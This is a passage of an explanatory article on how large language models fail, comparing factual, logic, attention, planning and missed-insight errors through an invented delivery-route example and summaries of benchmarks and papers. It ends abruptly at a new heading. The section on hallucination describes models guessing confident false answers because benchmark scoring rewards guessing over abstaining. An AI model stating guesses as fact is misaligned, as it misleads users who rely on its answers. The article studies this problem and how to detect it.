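# Kinds of failure in large language models: factual errors, logic errors, attention failures, poor planning and missed insights

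## Five ways a language model can fail at the same task

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats until the answer is complete. Its developers set its internal numbers, called weights, by training it on a very large body of text. The trained model can draw information from two sources. Its weights retain part of what the training text contained, and its context is all the text available to it when it produces the next token: the user's request, any accompanying documents and whatever the model has written so far.

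Many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through the problem, before they answer. Some models also act as agents, meaning they have access to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The software around an agent, called the harness, controls what information the model receives and retains, and what actions it can take.

Researchers usually measure language models with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets models 68 data-analysis tasks containing 2,225 questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average of these marks within each task and then across tasks. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.45%. That score doesn't show whether the model wrote faulty code, lost track of a filter the user had set twenty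 questions earlier, or misunderstood the statistics. To find out, Xu and colleagues had a second AI system review 3,207 wrong answers using the code, the reference solution and the record of the run. Other researchers derive their categories from the failures themselves, as *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) does with its 17 types.

### One delivery round, five faults

The five kinds of failure below are a working division, not an established taxonomy. An invented case shows how they differ. A small distributor asks an assistant built on a language model to plan tomorrow's delivery round for one van. The assistant receives a thread of sixty emails in which twelve customers give their addresses, opening hours and special requests. The van weighs seven tonnes when loaded, leaves at eight and must be back by five. In each version of the story, one thing goes wrong.

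A factual error is a false statement about the world that the model supplies from its own stored knowledge. The route crosses a bridge that no email mentions, and the assistant writes that the bridge can carry ten tonnes. The true limit is five, so the driver has to turn back. If the assistant had repeated a wrong limit from a customer's email, it would not be a factual error in this sense, because the false statement would have come from the context.

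The assistant makes a logic error about opening hours. A logic error is a step that does not follow from the premises the model is using, whether or not those premises are true. According to one email, the café closes at three, and according to another, the garden centre closes later than the café. The assistant concludes that the garden centre will be open at half past four, when in fact it closes at four. Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. In the bridge case, the assistant reasons validly that a seven-tonne van may cross a bridge with a ten-tonne limit, but the ten-tonne figure is false.

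In the ninth email a customer gives an address in Mill Lane, and in the forty-first she writes that she has moved to Station Road. The assistant sends the van to Mill Lane. This is an attention failure, in which the model overlooks, loses or misreads information in its input. The term describes the error without implying a mechanism, although most language models contain a component called "attention". Models are known to have trouble with details that change. In the tests in *Unable to Forget* (2025), a value in the context changed repeatedly, and most wrong answers were values from before the final update. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared 39 models and found that in all of them, old information disrupted recall of new information more than new information disrupted recall of old.

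In a planning failure, the model chooses a bad overall approach, order of steps or use of time and resources, even if it carries out each step correctly. Suppose the assistant has every address and closing time right, and always sends the van to the nearest remaining customer. The pharmacy accepts parcels only before noon, and the van gets there at two. By five o'clock three parcels are still on board, although another order would have served all twelve customers.

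In the last version, the schedule is tighter, and twelve separate stops do not fit into the day in any order. One customer describes her office as "above the old bank in Corn Street". Another gives his address as 3 Corn Street, the door beside the cash machine. They share a building, so a single stop for both would save the half hour needed to fit everyone in. The assistant never connects the two descriptions, reports that it found no order that serves everyone, and leaves one customer for the next day. This is a missed insight, because the model never finds the idea that would make the problem solvable, though it may state nothing false. If an email had said outright that the two were neighbours and the model had ignored it, that would have been an attention failure.

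| Kind | Single change that repairs the run | What a checker needs to notice the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Put the bridge's true limit into the context | An outside source, such as the highway authority's records |
| Logic error | Replace the bad step with what the emails support: the garden centre closes some time after three | The premises and the step, with no knowledge of the town |
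| Attention failure | Repeat the new address next to the request | The whole thread, and an understanding that the later email replaces the earlier one |
| Planning failure | Supply a workable order of stops | All opening hours and driving times, and proof that a better order exists |
| Missed insight | Add a hint to look for customers at the same premises | Knowledge of the idea itself, since no sentence in the output is wrong |

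The middle column describes interventions, in which someone reruns a failed task with one thing changed to see whether the failure disappears. *Aegis* (2025) took agents that had mishandled a tool's output during a long run and gave them the same operation in isolation. The models then performed it correctly and consistently, which suggests that the surrounding context had distracted them rather than that they lacked the ability. An intervention has to be narrow to be informative. Giving the assistant a complete schedule would fix the failure in all five versions, so it would not show which kind of failure had occurred.

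Broad error labels have the same weakness. *PlanningBench* (2026) tests models on scheduling and allocation problems similar to the delivery round, and gives each failure one primary label. "Wrong calculation / assignment" accounts for 60.9% to 83.5% of errors, depending on the model. But that label covers numerical, temporal, scheduling, allocation and logical mistakes, so a developer can't tell from it whether to correct an inference or supply a better order. Omitted constraints have their own label and account for 4.2% to 19.9% of errors.

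### Symptom, cause and stage

A symptom is what an observer can see in the output or its results, and all five kinds of failure can produce the same symptom. For example, the van might reach the garden centre after closing time because the assistant recalled a false closing time, inferred one that did not follow, overlooked an email with new hours, put the stops in a bad order, or planned an unnecessary second trip to Corn Street that took half an hour.

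The cause may also lie outside the model. If the email thread is too long for the context, the harness may cut off the message about Station Road before it reaches the model, and the van still goes to Mill Lane. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "context miss", where an agent overlooks relevant information from its history, from "insufficient context", where essential information is missing from the input. Only a context miss is an attention failure. Insufficient context has to be fixed in the software, and improving how the model reads would not help. Which of the two is more common will vary from system to system. In the runs analysed in *PIVOT* (2026), which presents a method for refining agents' plans, ignored information was the most frequent problem, ahead of missing information.

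In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and recorded each fault's type, symptom and root cause separately. They identified 34 types, 12 symptoms and 12 root causes. The faults include truncated prompts and overflowing contexts. But because the evidence comes from bug reports and code changes, it covers the harness far better than a model's reasoning. The most common root causes are mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that a project depends on (21.9%).

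The stage of a failure is the point in the task at which the fault appears. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) divides failures first by stage, into task planning, task execution and response generation, and then into 19 causes. The stage does not determine the kind of failure. It is an attention failure if the assistant uses the old address when planning the route, and also if it plans the route correctly but puts the old address in its message to the driver. The false weight limit enters during planning but is still a factual error. A planning failure is a bad plan, even if the problem is only discovered at a later stage.

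### Several causes, and errors that later steps inherit

A single run can fail in several ways. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must discover an environment's rules by acting in it, manually analyzes 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Too little exploration was a factor in 38 of them, trouble retrieving or prioritizing earlier evidence in 27, repetition of invalid actions in 13 and inability to plan in 2. These counts total 80, which means many runs had more than one label. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) also allows several errors per sample.

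This complicates testing for a fault by changing one thing at a time. If the assistant has both the wrong weight limit and an unworkable order of stops, the round will still fail if only one of them is corrected. So a fault may have been present even if correcting it doesn't help. Similarly, a model can keep failing after researchers improve one of its abilities in general. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) steers a model's attention towards the relevant steps of a problem. In a sample of 300 cases that still failed, 42% were reasoning errors and 21.5% were computational errors. The paper's explanation is that better focus cannot fully make up for weak logic or gaps in knowledge.

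An early error can also make later steps go wrong. Once the assistant has chosen Mill Lane, it calculates a driving time to Mill Lane, uses that to work out an arrival time for the next customer, and writes to that customer with the result. Each of these steps is correct in itself but produces a wrong result because it builds on an earlier one. Xu and colleagues call this a cascade error. It was the largest of their three categories of long-horizon error, ahead of failing to recall earlier information and working from the wrong version of the analysis. Together, the three categories accounted for 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi K2.6. Average accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and the last tenth of a task. In software development, *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports single early mistakes that caused test failures across dozens of later milestones.

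Xu and colleagues also tried to stop earlier results from carrying over to later questions. Once per task, they deleted the variables and intermediate results from GPT-5.4's working environment but kept the conversation. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose slightly in tasks where the uninterrupted run had scored low or mid-range, and fell substantially where it had scored high. This fits the idea that a reset removes both corrupted and useful results. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because they grouped the tasks by the same scores they used as the baseline, and chance variation between runs would push the results in the same direction.

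When one error leads to many, an analyst has to decide which to count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a plan that directs all later work to the wrong part of a program, causing four visible defects. It records the planning error, as the first upstream failure, because counting every symptom gives too much weight to long runs. *PIVOT* looks for the earliest decision at which another choice would plausibly have led to a correct outcome. Bi and colleagues object to choosing the first anomaly because capable agents often correct their early mistakes. If the assistant misreads a house number at the start and corrects it two steps later, for example, that method would count a harmless mistake as the cause of the failure. They instead choose the error whose later effects best explain the bad result. Language models also find this choice hard. GPT-5.1 reached 18.15% accuracy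 on Bi and colleagues' failure-attribution data when asked to diagnose failed runs without further aids. Bi and colleagues attribute such results to a tendency to mistake correlated symptoms for causes.

### How two published schemes divide the ground

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys the research literature and sorts failures along two axes. The first is the type of reasoning. Embodied reasoning depends on interaction with a physical environment, while non-embodied reasoning is either informal (everyday and social judgement) or formal (logic, mathematics and code). The second is the nature and origin of the failure. Fundamental failures stem from a model's architecture or training and affect many tasks, application-specific limitations occur in particular domains, and robustness issues appear when small changes in wording alter the result.

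The survey defines a reasoning failure as a significant departure from logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness, which covers the garden centre, the changed address and the bridge. The axis of reasoning type separates the first two. Faulty inference falls under formal reasoning, while old information that disrupts the retrieval of newer updates falls under informal reasoning, as a limit of working memory. Neither axis has a general class for false statements of fact such as the bridge's weight limit. Planning comes up under groups of cooperating agents and under robots, but has no category of its own. The shared building is closest to what the survey calls compositional reasoning, where a model can handle each piece of information and fails to combine them, but there is no general class for ideas that never appear. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature,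 and therefore their survey, covers too little of multi-turn and interactive settings like the delivery assistant's. Their robustness category does include a failure that the five kinds miss. An assistant may plan the round correctly on Monday and fail on Tuesday when the same request is worded differently, and a single run can't show this.

*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) describes a tool of the same name that audits individual reasoning traces for five types of error. Knowledge errors are close to factual errors, though they also include misuse of knowledge the model has. Formal errors break strict rules, such as those of arithmetic or programming syntax. Overthinking is redundant reasoning that takes time without improving the result, and safety covers harmful content and leaks of sensitive information. Logical errors include both incoherent inferences and flawed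 strategies, so the garden centre mistake and the badly ordered round would both count as logical errors. The tool has no category for overlooked input or missed insights.

The last omission is hard to avoid because of how Zhang and colleagues tested the tool. They had GPT-5.4 plant errors in sound traces, and human reviewers kept 130 examples in which the error fit exactly one category and could be identified from the trace alone. An idea that never occurs leaves nothing in the trace to identify. Even among the planted errors, some types were much easier to find than others. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the five models they tried as auditor, the tool found 97.0% of the safety errors, 66.7% of the knowledge errors and 48.2% of the logical errors. An audit that reports few logical errors may therefore have missed more of them than it found.

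## Factual errors: facts never stored and facts not recalled

In the delivery example, the assistant wrote that a bridge could carry ten tonnes when the true limit was five. Training may never have stored the true limit in the model's weights, or the weights may contain it and the model failed to recall it for this request. Ordinary grading gives both errors a zero, but a missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, while an unrecalled fact calls for better use of what the model has already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiProfile, a benchmark that separates the two cases.

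### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. Every fact links a subject, which comes first in the source text, to an object, which comes later. One of the paper's examples is that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A direct question asks for the object (where did Oasis first play?), and a reverse question asks for the subject (which famous band first played at the Boardwalk?).

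Two of the ten questions test storage. One gives the model the opening of the Wikipedia text, about a hundred words cut off just before the object, and the model has to complete the sentence, which is close to what it did in training. The other gives the same passage but ends with a direct question, because a model trained for conversation may continue the passage sensibly without naming the club. The passage never contains the answer.

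Four more questions test knowledge without the passage. They are the direct and the reverse question, each asked once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday wording. The last four are multiple-choice versions, which test whether the model can recognise the answer.

Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to every question from each of 13 models, with and without "thinking", their term for a reasoning trace of any kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 13 models, marked the answers, about 4.5 million in all. A question's grade is c/(c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones, leaving out answers too vague to mark. The model passes the question if the grade is above 0.5, which takes at least five correct answers when all eight can be marked.

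By the paper's definition, a model stores a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage questions, and knows the fact only if it passes all four knowledge questions. One storage question is enough because a model that reliably reproduces a hard-to-guess fact must have the information somewhere in its weights, even if it fails the other question. Knowledge requires passing all four because a model that knows a fact should still recall it when the wording or direction of the question changes. The model always answers the storage questions without thinking, because it might otherwise derive the answer from other facts.

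Suppose a model completes the Oasis passage correctly seven times out of eight. It passes both direct questions, but names Oasis only three times out of eight on one reverse question and twice on the other. The fact is stored, but the model does not reliably recall it without thinking. If thinking raises the score on both reverse questions to six out of eight, and the model still passes the direct ones, the fact is classed as "recall with thinking". If the reverse scores stay at three and two, it is classed as a recall failure.

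There are five such profiles. The table gives their shares, in percent of facts, for four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
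| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Inference without storage | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The last profile covers answers that a model can work out or guess. For example, the model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club, and that new bands often played there. This profile is rare, and Calderon and colleagues consider it less reliable than the others.

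### Where recall fails

The strongest models in the test, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, store 95–98% of the facts. They fail to recall 25–33% of them without thinking (26–34% in the paper's detailed results) and 11–12% with thinking. Even for GPT-5.2, which stores fewer facts, recall failures account for more than 70% of the facts it fails to produce.

Language models make the most errors on rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro stores 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Of the facts it stores, it directly recalls 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. Earlier researchers usually attributed errors on rare facts to a shortage of capacity. That explanation still fits small models, which also have a wide gap in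 storage.

The direction of a question also affects recall. GPT-5 passes the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it stores and the reverse questions for 74%. This resembles the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often cannot answer who or what B is. A model that had learned the link in only one direction should struggle with reverse questions in any format. But in multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer. The multiple-choice evidence is a little weak because the options themselves can help. In the paper's sample item, the reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one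 of the four options is Friends Again, which the question rules out. Wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

The paper also argues that larger models store more facts without necessarily recalling them better. In Google's Gemma 3 family, storage failures fall from 85% of facts in the model with 1 billion parameters (weights) to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. But the larger model also stores more facts that it could fail to recall. Among the facts each model stores, the share it cannot recall even with thinking falls from about 91% to about 41%. Recall therefore improves with size in this family, though it is still much less complete than storage is in the frontier models.

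Several features of the test affect how far these results reach:

- The rules build in part of the gap. Storage needs one pass out of two and knowledge needs four out of four. GPT-5 passes all four questions for only about 65% of the facts it stores, well below its rate on either direction alone. The direct questions by themselves still leave 17% of its stored facts unrecalled, so the gap does not come from the rules alone. It also persisted when Calderon and colleagues tried other thresholds, up to 0.99.
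- The definition of storage is behavioural. Nobody looked inside the weights, which the makers of most of these models do not release. A hundred words about Oasis may narrow the choice of clubs enough for a good guess, which would overstate storage. A model may also hold a fact and fail both storage questions.
- The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text. A model that stores 98% of them may store far fewer weight limits of local bridges.
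- Each fact takes a single step to answer. Questions that combine several facts may fail in other ways.

Faulty questions probably account for few of the models' failures. An automated pipeline wrote and filtered the questions. The researchers then checked 237 facts on which the leading models all failed at least one question, and removed 43. They found three errors in a further sample of 50 facts that three of four models got wrong.

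### What thinking recovers

In models trained to reason before they answer, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts they store but do not recall directly. It helps most where direct recall is weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gains 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gains 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrows the gap between the two from nine points to two.

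This is surprising, because saying where Oasis first played requires no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that a model that named the wrong club in all eight attempts now names the right one in two. It might let the model infer the club from other things it knows about Manchester. Or it might help the model find the stored fact, for instance by letting it write out details of the band's early history that resemble the original passage.

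Greater variety would make correct answers appear more often but less consistently. Correct answers became more consistent in the models trained to think, so variety is not the main cause. Inference is harder to rule out. Thinking turned only 5–20% of the unstored facts into known ones, which favours the third explanation, recall, because a model cannot recall a fact it has not stored. But Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never stored the Boardwalk fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer. They prefer recall as the simpler explanation for facts that take one step.

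The benefit of thinking may depend on how the developers trained the model. The Gemma 3 models have no special training for thinking, so the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. In the versions with 4 billion parameters or more, this made a correct answer more likely to appear among the eight answers, but the models became less consistent. Thinking also takes more computing time, and to save that time a system has to predict which questions need it. For the frontier models, 10–20% of the facts are accessible only with thinking.

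### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model that cannot recall a fact may give a false answer instead of declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers trace such answers, called hallucinations, to two stages of a model's development.

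The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They test this judge on an even mixture of true statements and random errors, and prove that

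error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ.

Here V/E is the number of valid responses divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday it is tiny, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so the judge can do no better than chance on a birthday missing from the training text. Its error rate is then close to one half, and the error rate when writing is close to one.

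For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is compatible with models storing nearly all of WikiProfile's rare facts, if those facts are rare only by the standards of an encyclopedia. Other websites copy and repeat Wikipedia, whereas a private person's birthday may appear in a single obituary.

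The bound applies to models straight after pretraining, and later training could teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

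Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives this later stage because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains, so even a wild guess raises its expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

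Their remedy is to charge for errors. Choose a confidence level t, deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, and give zero for abstaining. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which does not fit its own formula and would make guessing pay from a confidence of two thirds.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even. At 60% it loses 0.6 points, and should abstain. With t = 0 there is no penalty and guessing always pays, as on most current benchmarks.

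Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold t, as some school exams state their penalties for wrong answers. Otherwise the instructions don't specify how cautious a model should be, and which model scores best depends on an unstated threshold. They also want the penalties in mainstream benchmarks. A separate hallucination test would do little if all the mainstream ones continued to reward guessing.

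The proof about scoring is sound, but it concerns incentives. The 2025 paper reports no experiment that trains models under different marking rules and compares how often they guess. It includes OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred outputs. These measurements are consistent with the argument but do not show that benchmark scoring caused the change. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*, again attributes unwarranted guessing to next-word prediction and accuracy-based evaluation.

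### Frontier models on a test that scores abstention

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. It measures whether models recall facts and whether they abstain when they lack the knowledge (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original set had 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and abstaining scores zero, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. The net score runs from −100 to 100. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus came first and that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones.

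Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old one, so easier questions cannot explain the rise.

The ranking by accuracy alone is different, with Claude Fable 5.1 first at 68% correct. Its net score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstains or gives a partial answer on about 10%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, which gives about 69% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly, and abstains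 or answers partially on the remaining 37%.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon 59. With a one-point penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 46 and Carbon 54. If each model's answers stayed the same under other penalties, the two would tie at roughly half a point, and under the three-point penalty for t = 0.75, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Fable 5.1 might abstain more often if the instructions announced a heavier penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated.

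A model that abstains can also miss questions it could have answered correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three by net score, so its accuracy is at most about 48%. The benchmark doesn't show how often Argon abstains on facts it stores and could have recalled with more thinking.

### Detecting a false statement

The most direct way to check a statement is to look it up. This requires no access to the model, and a correct source can then be added to the context to fix the error. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. They add that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose answers are graded only as right or wrong still gains by guessing when a search is inconclusive.

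A lookup also requires a question with one clear answer. When Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, they ran each draft question through a model connected to Google Search. They rejected 10.6% of the direct questions, even though these were about facts in Wikipedia, because the result was a request for clarification, several answers, or an answer that depended on how the question was interpreted. For a minor road bridge, there may be no online source.

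Other methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model. One asks the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model selects its words, and checks whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures how much they disagree. A program groups answers that mean the same thing and computes −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The entropy is zero if all the answers agree. If 15 answers split evenly among three birthdays, it is ln 3, about 1.1, and the program flags the answer as doubtful.

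Entropy does not reveal an error when all 15 answers make the same false claim. If a model names the same wrong club every time a user asks where Oasis first played, the entropy is zero, as it would be if the model gave the correct answer, the Boardwalk, every time. Taking more samples does not help, because they repeat the error.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They asked models trivia and school science questions from two collections, and recorded each model's preferred answer plus 15 random samples for each question. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested how well several methods told wrong answers from right ones, using AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance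 and 1 is perfect.

Across four models and both collections, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their agreement between samples. Scores fall below 0.5 when some correct answers vary a little and so look more doubtful than the errors. The problem is unlikely to disappear as models grow, because in the two model families Tan and colleagues examined, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

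Signals from the model itself also weaken on self-consistent errors, but less. The probability that the model gave to the words of its answer scored 0.46–0.63, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.53–0.75. The best signal came from a probe, a small classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Probes trained and tested on the same collection scored 0.75–0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86–0.96 on varying ones. Probes trained on one collection and tested on the other scored 0.69–0.79, which is closer to real use, where developers cannot know in advance what users will ask.

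A second model can help because it tends to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. This raised the range for self-consistent errors to 0.81–0.93 when training and test questions came from the same collection.

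In one comparison, on science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model alone scored 0.825 and a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874. The second probe needs only the text of the answer, so an outsider could use an open model to check a closed one whose developer keeps its hidden states private. Tan and colleagues tried this only on open models from 2024, and the largest model that supplied answers had 14 billion parameters. A frontier model's remaining errors probably concern harder facts, which an open verifier may not have stored either.

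## Logic errors: invalid steps in written proofs

An inference is valid if no possible situation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. The delivery assistant's inference about the garden centre is invalid because a business that closes after three may still be shut by half past four. The inference would still be invalid if the garden centre closed at six and the driver found it open.

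When a proof states all its premises, a checker can find an invalid step without knowing the subject. Suppose someone argues that every parcel for the pharmacy needs refrigeration, that this parcel needs refrigeration, and that it must therefore be for the pharmacy. The argument has the form "every A is B, x is B, so x is A". If A is "dog", B is "animal" and x is a cat, the premises are true but the conclusion is false, so the form is invalid. But writers leave out premises that they expect their readers to know. A step may look invalid only because it relies on an unstated theorem, and a checker who doesn't know the theorem can't tell the omission from a mistake.

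### Proofs about robot routes

*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (Yang, Tazwar and colleagues, 2026) tests models on proofs about planning routes for robots and vehicles. For most such problems, no known method finds the best route quickly, so engineers use algorithms that find a good route, and they prove how far from the best it can be. If the route is never more than a factor of α worse than the best one, α is the algorithm's approximation ratio. The benchmark has 34 tasks from 11 published papers, on problems such as covering an area with a robot that has to recharge. The model receives the problem and the algorithm, and has to work out the ratio and prove it.

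The paper's simplest illustration is the Christofides algorithm, which plans a round trip through a set of points at no more than 3/2 times the lowest possible cost. The proof follows the algorithm:

1. Connect all the points by the cheapest possible network. It costs no more than the best tour, because a tour with one leg removed also connects all the points.
2. Take the points where an odd number of links meet, and join them in pairs as cheaply as possible. The best tour, restricted to these points, splits into two such pairings, and the cheaper one costs at most half the tour.
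3. Combine the two sets of links into a route and skip any point already visited. This adds no cost, provided that a direct trip never costs more than a detour.

The total is at most 1½ times that of the best tour. Intermediate results like the bounds in the first two steps are called lemmas. The condition in the third step is easy to overlook, and it fails if the direct road has an expensive toll. Yang and colleagues found models assuming such conditions in problems that did not guarantee them.

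They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5, and removed the names of well-known problems and algorithms because these could prompt a model to recite a memorised proof. GPT-5.2 compared each proof with the published one and scored it from 1 to 10 on the ratio and on the reasoning. A proof needed at least 7 on both to succeed. Without help, GPT-5.2 succeeded on nine of the 34 tasks, Grok 4.1 on five, Gemini 3 Pro on four and Qwen3.5 on three.

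The analysis of failed proofs separates logical errors from hallucinations. It divides logical errors into seven types: overgeneralization, oversimplification, missing edge cases, skipped computations, unusual results used without a citation, inequalities in the wrong direction, and unsupported inferences, where one claim is not enough to establish another. Unsupported inferences are by far the most common, with 160 cases when models had no help. "Hallucination" has a broader meaning here than in Kalai and colleagues' work. It covers adding assumptions, reasoning about an irrelevant or narrower problem, and omitting or contradicting a given constraint. The last type is the most frequent, and an omitted constraint would count as an attention failure rather than a factual error in the five-part division.

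Yang and colleagues repeated the test with different kinds of help, each time with and without a general template for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the total errors of all four models.

| Help given | Logical errors, no template | Logical errors, template | Hallucinations, no template | Hallucinations, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 272 | 239 | 216 | 244 |
| Lemmas | 230 | 255 | 154 | 162 |
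| Correct ratio | 285 | 293 | 137 | 129 |
| Lemmas and ratio | 222 | 198 | 103 | 81 |

### Why lemmas might prevent logic errors

The lemmas came from the published proofs. Providing them without the template raised the number of successful proofs from 21 to 48 out of 136, and cut hallucinations by 29% and logical errors by 15%. The drop in logical errors is more surprising, because a lemma supplies knowledge but doesn't improve a model's inferences.

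Some of these errors probably began as missing knowledge. Suppose a model proving the 3/2 ratio doesn't recall that the pairing is at most half as long as the best tour. The proof needs that bound, so the model states it without an argument, and the judge records an unsupported inference. If the lemma is in its context, the model can cite it, and the same step is sound.

The counts only partly support this explanation. Lemmas reduced logical errors in three of the four comparisons, including both in which the models already had the correct ratio. In the fourth, with the reasoning template but without the correct ratio, logical errors rose slightly, from 239 to 255. The totals also depend on how many proofs failed. If they cover only unsuccessful proofs, as Yang and colleagues' description implies, the average failed proof without the template had 2.4 logical errors before the lemmas were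 added and 2.6 after. The lemmas would then have turned some failures into successes and left the remaining failures about as faulty as before.

The lemmas also gave the model much of the plan, and perhaps the idea that makes the proof possible, since a model that has the bounds on the network and the pairing can guess that it should add them. The results therefore don't show the effect of knowledge alone. A cleaner test would compare these lemmas with an outline that contains no lemmas, and with true lemmas that the proof doesn't need.

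Most of the logical errors remained, and some were misuses of the lemmas. Models often applied a lemma without checking its conditions, which looks more like a failure of inference than a gap in knowledge. Another weakness is that GPT-5.2 graded its own proofs as well as its competitors', although four human annotators checked the quality of its grading.

### Risk assigned to the wrong party

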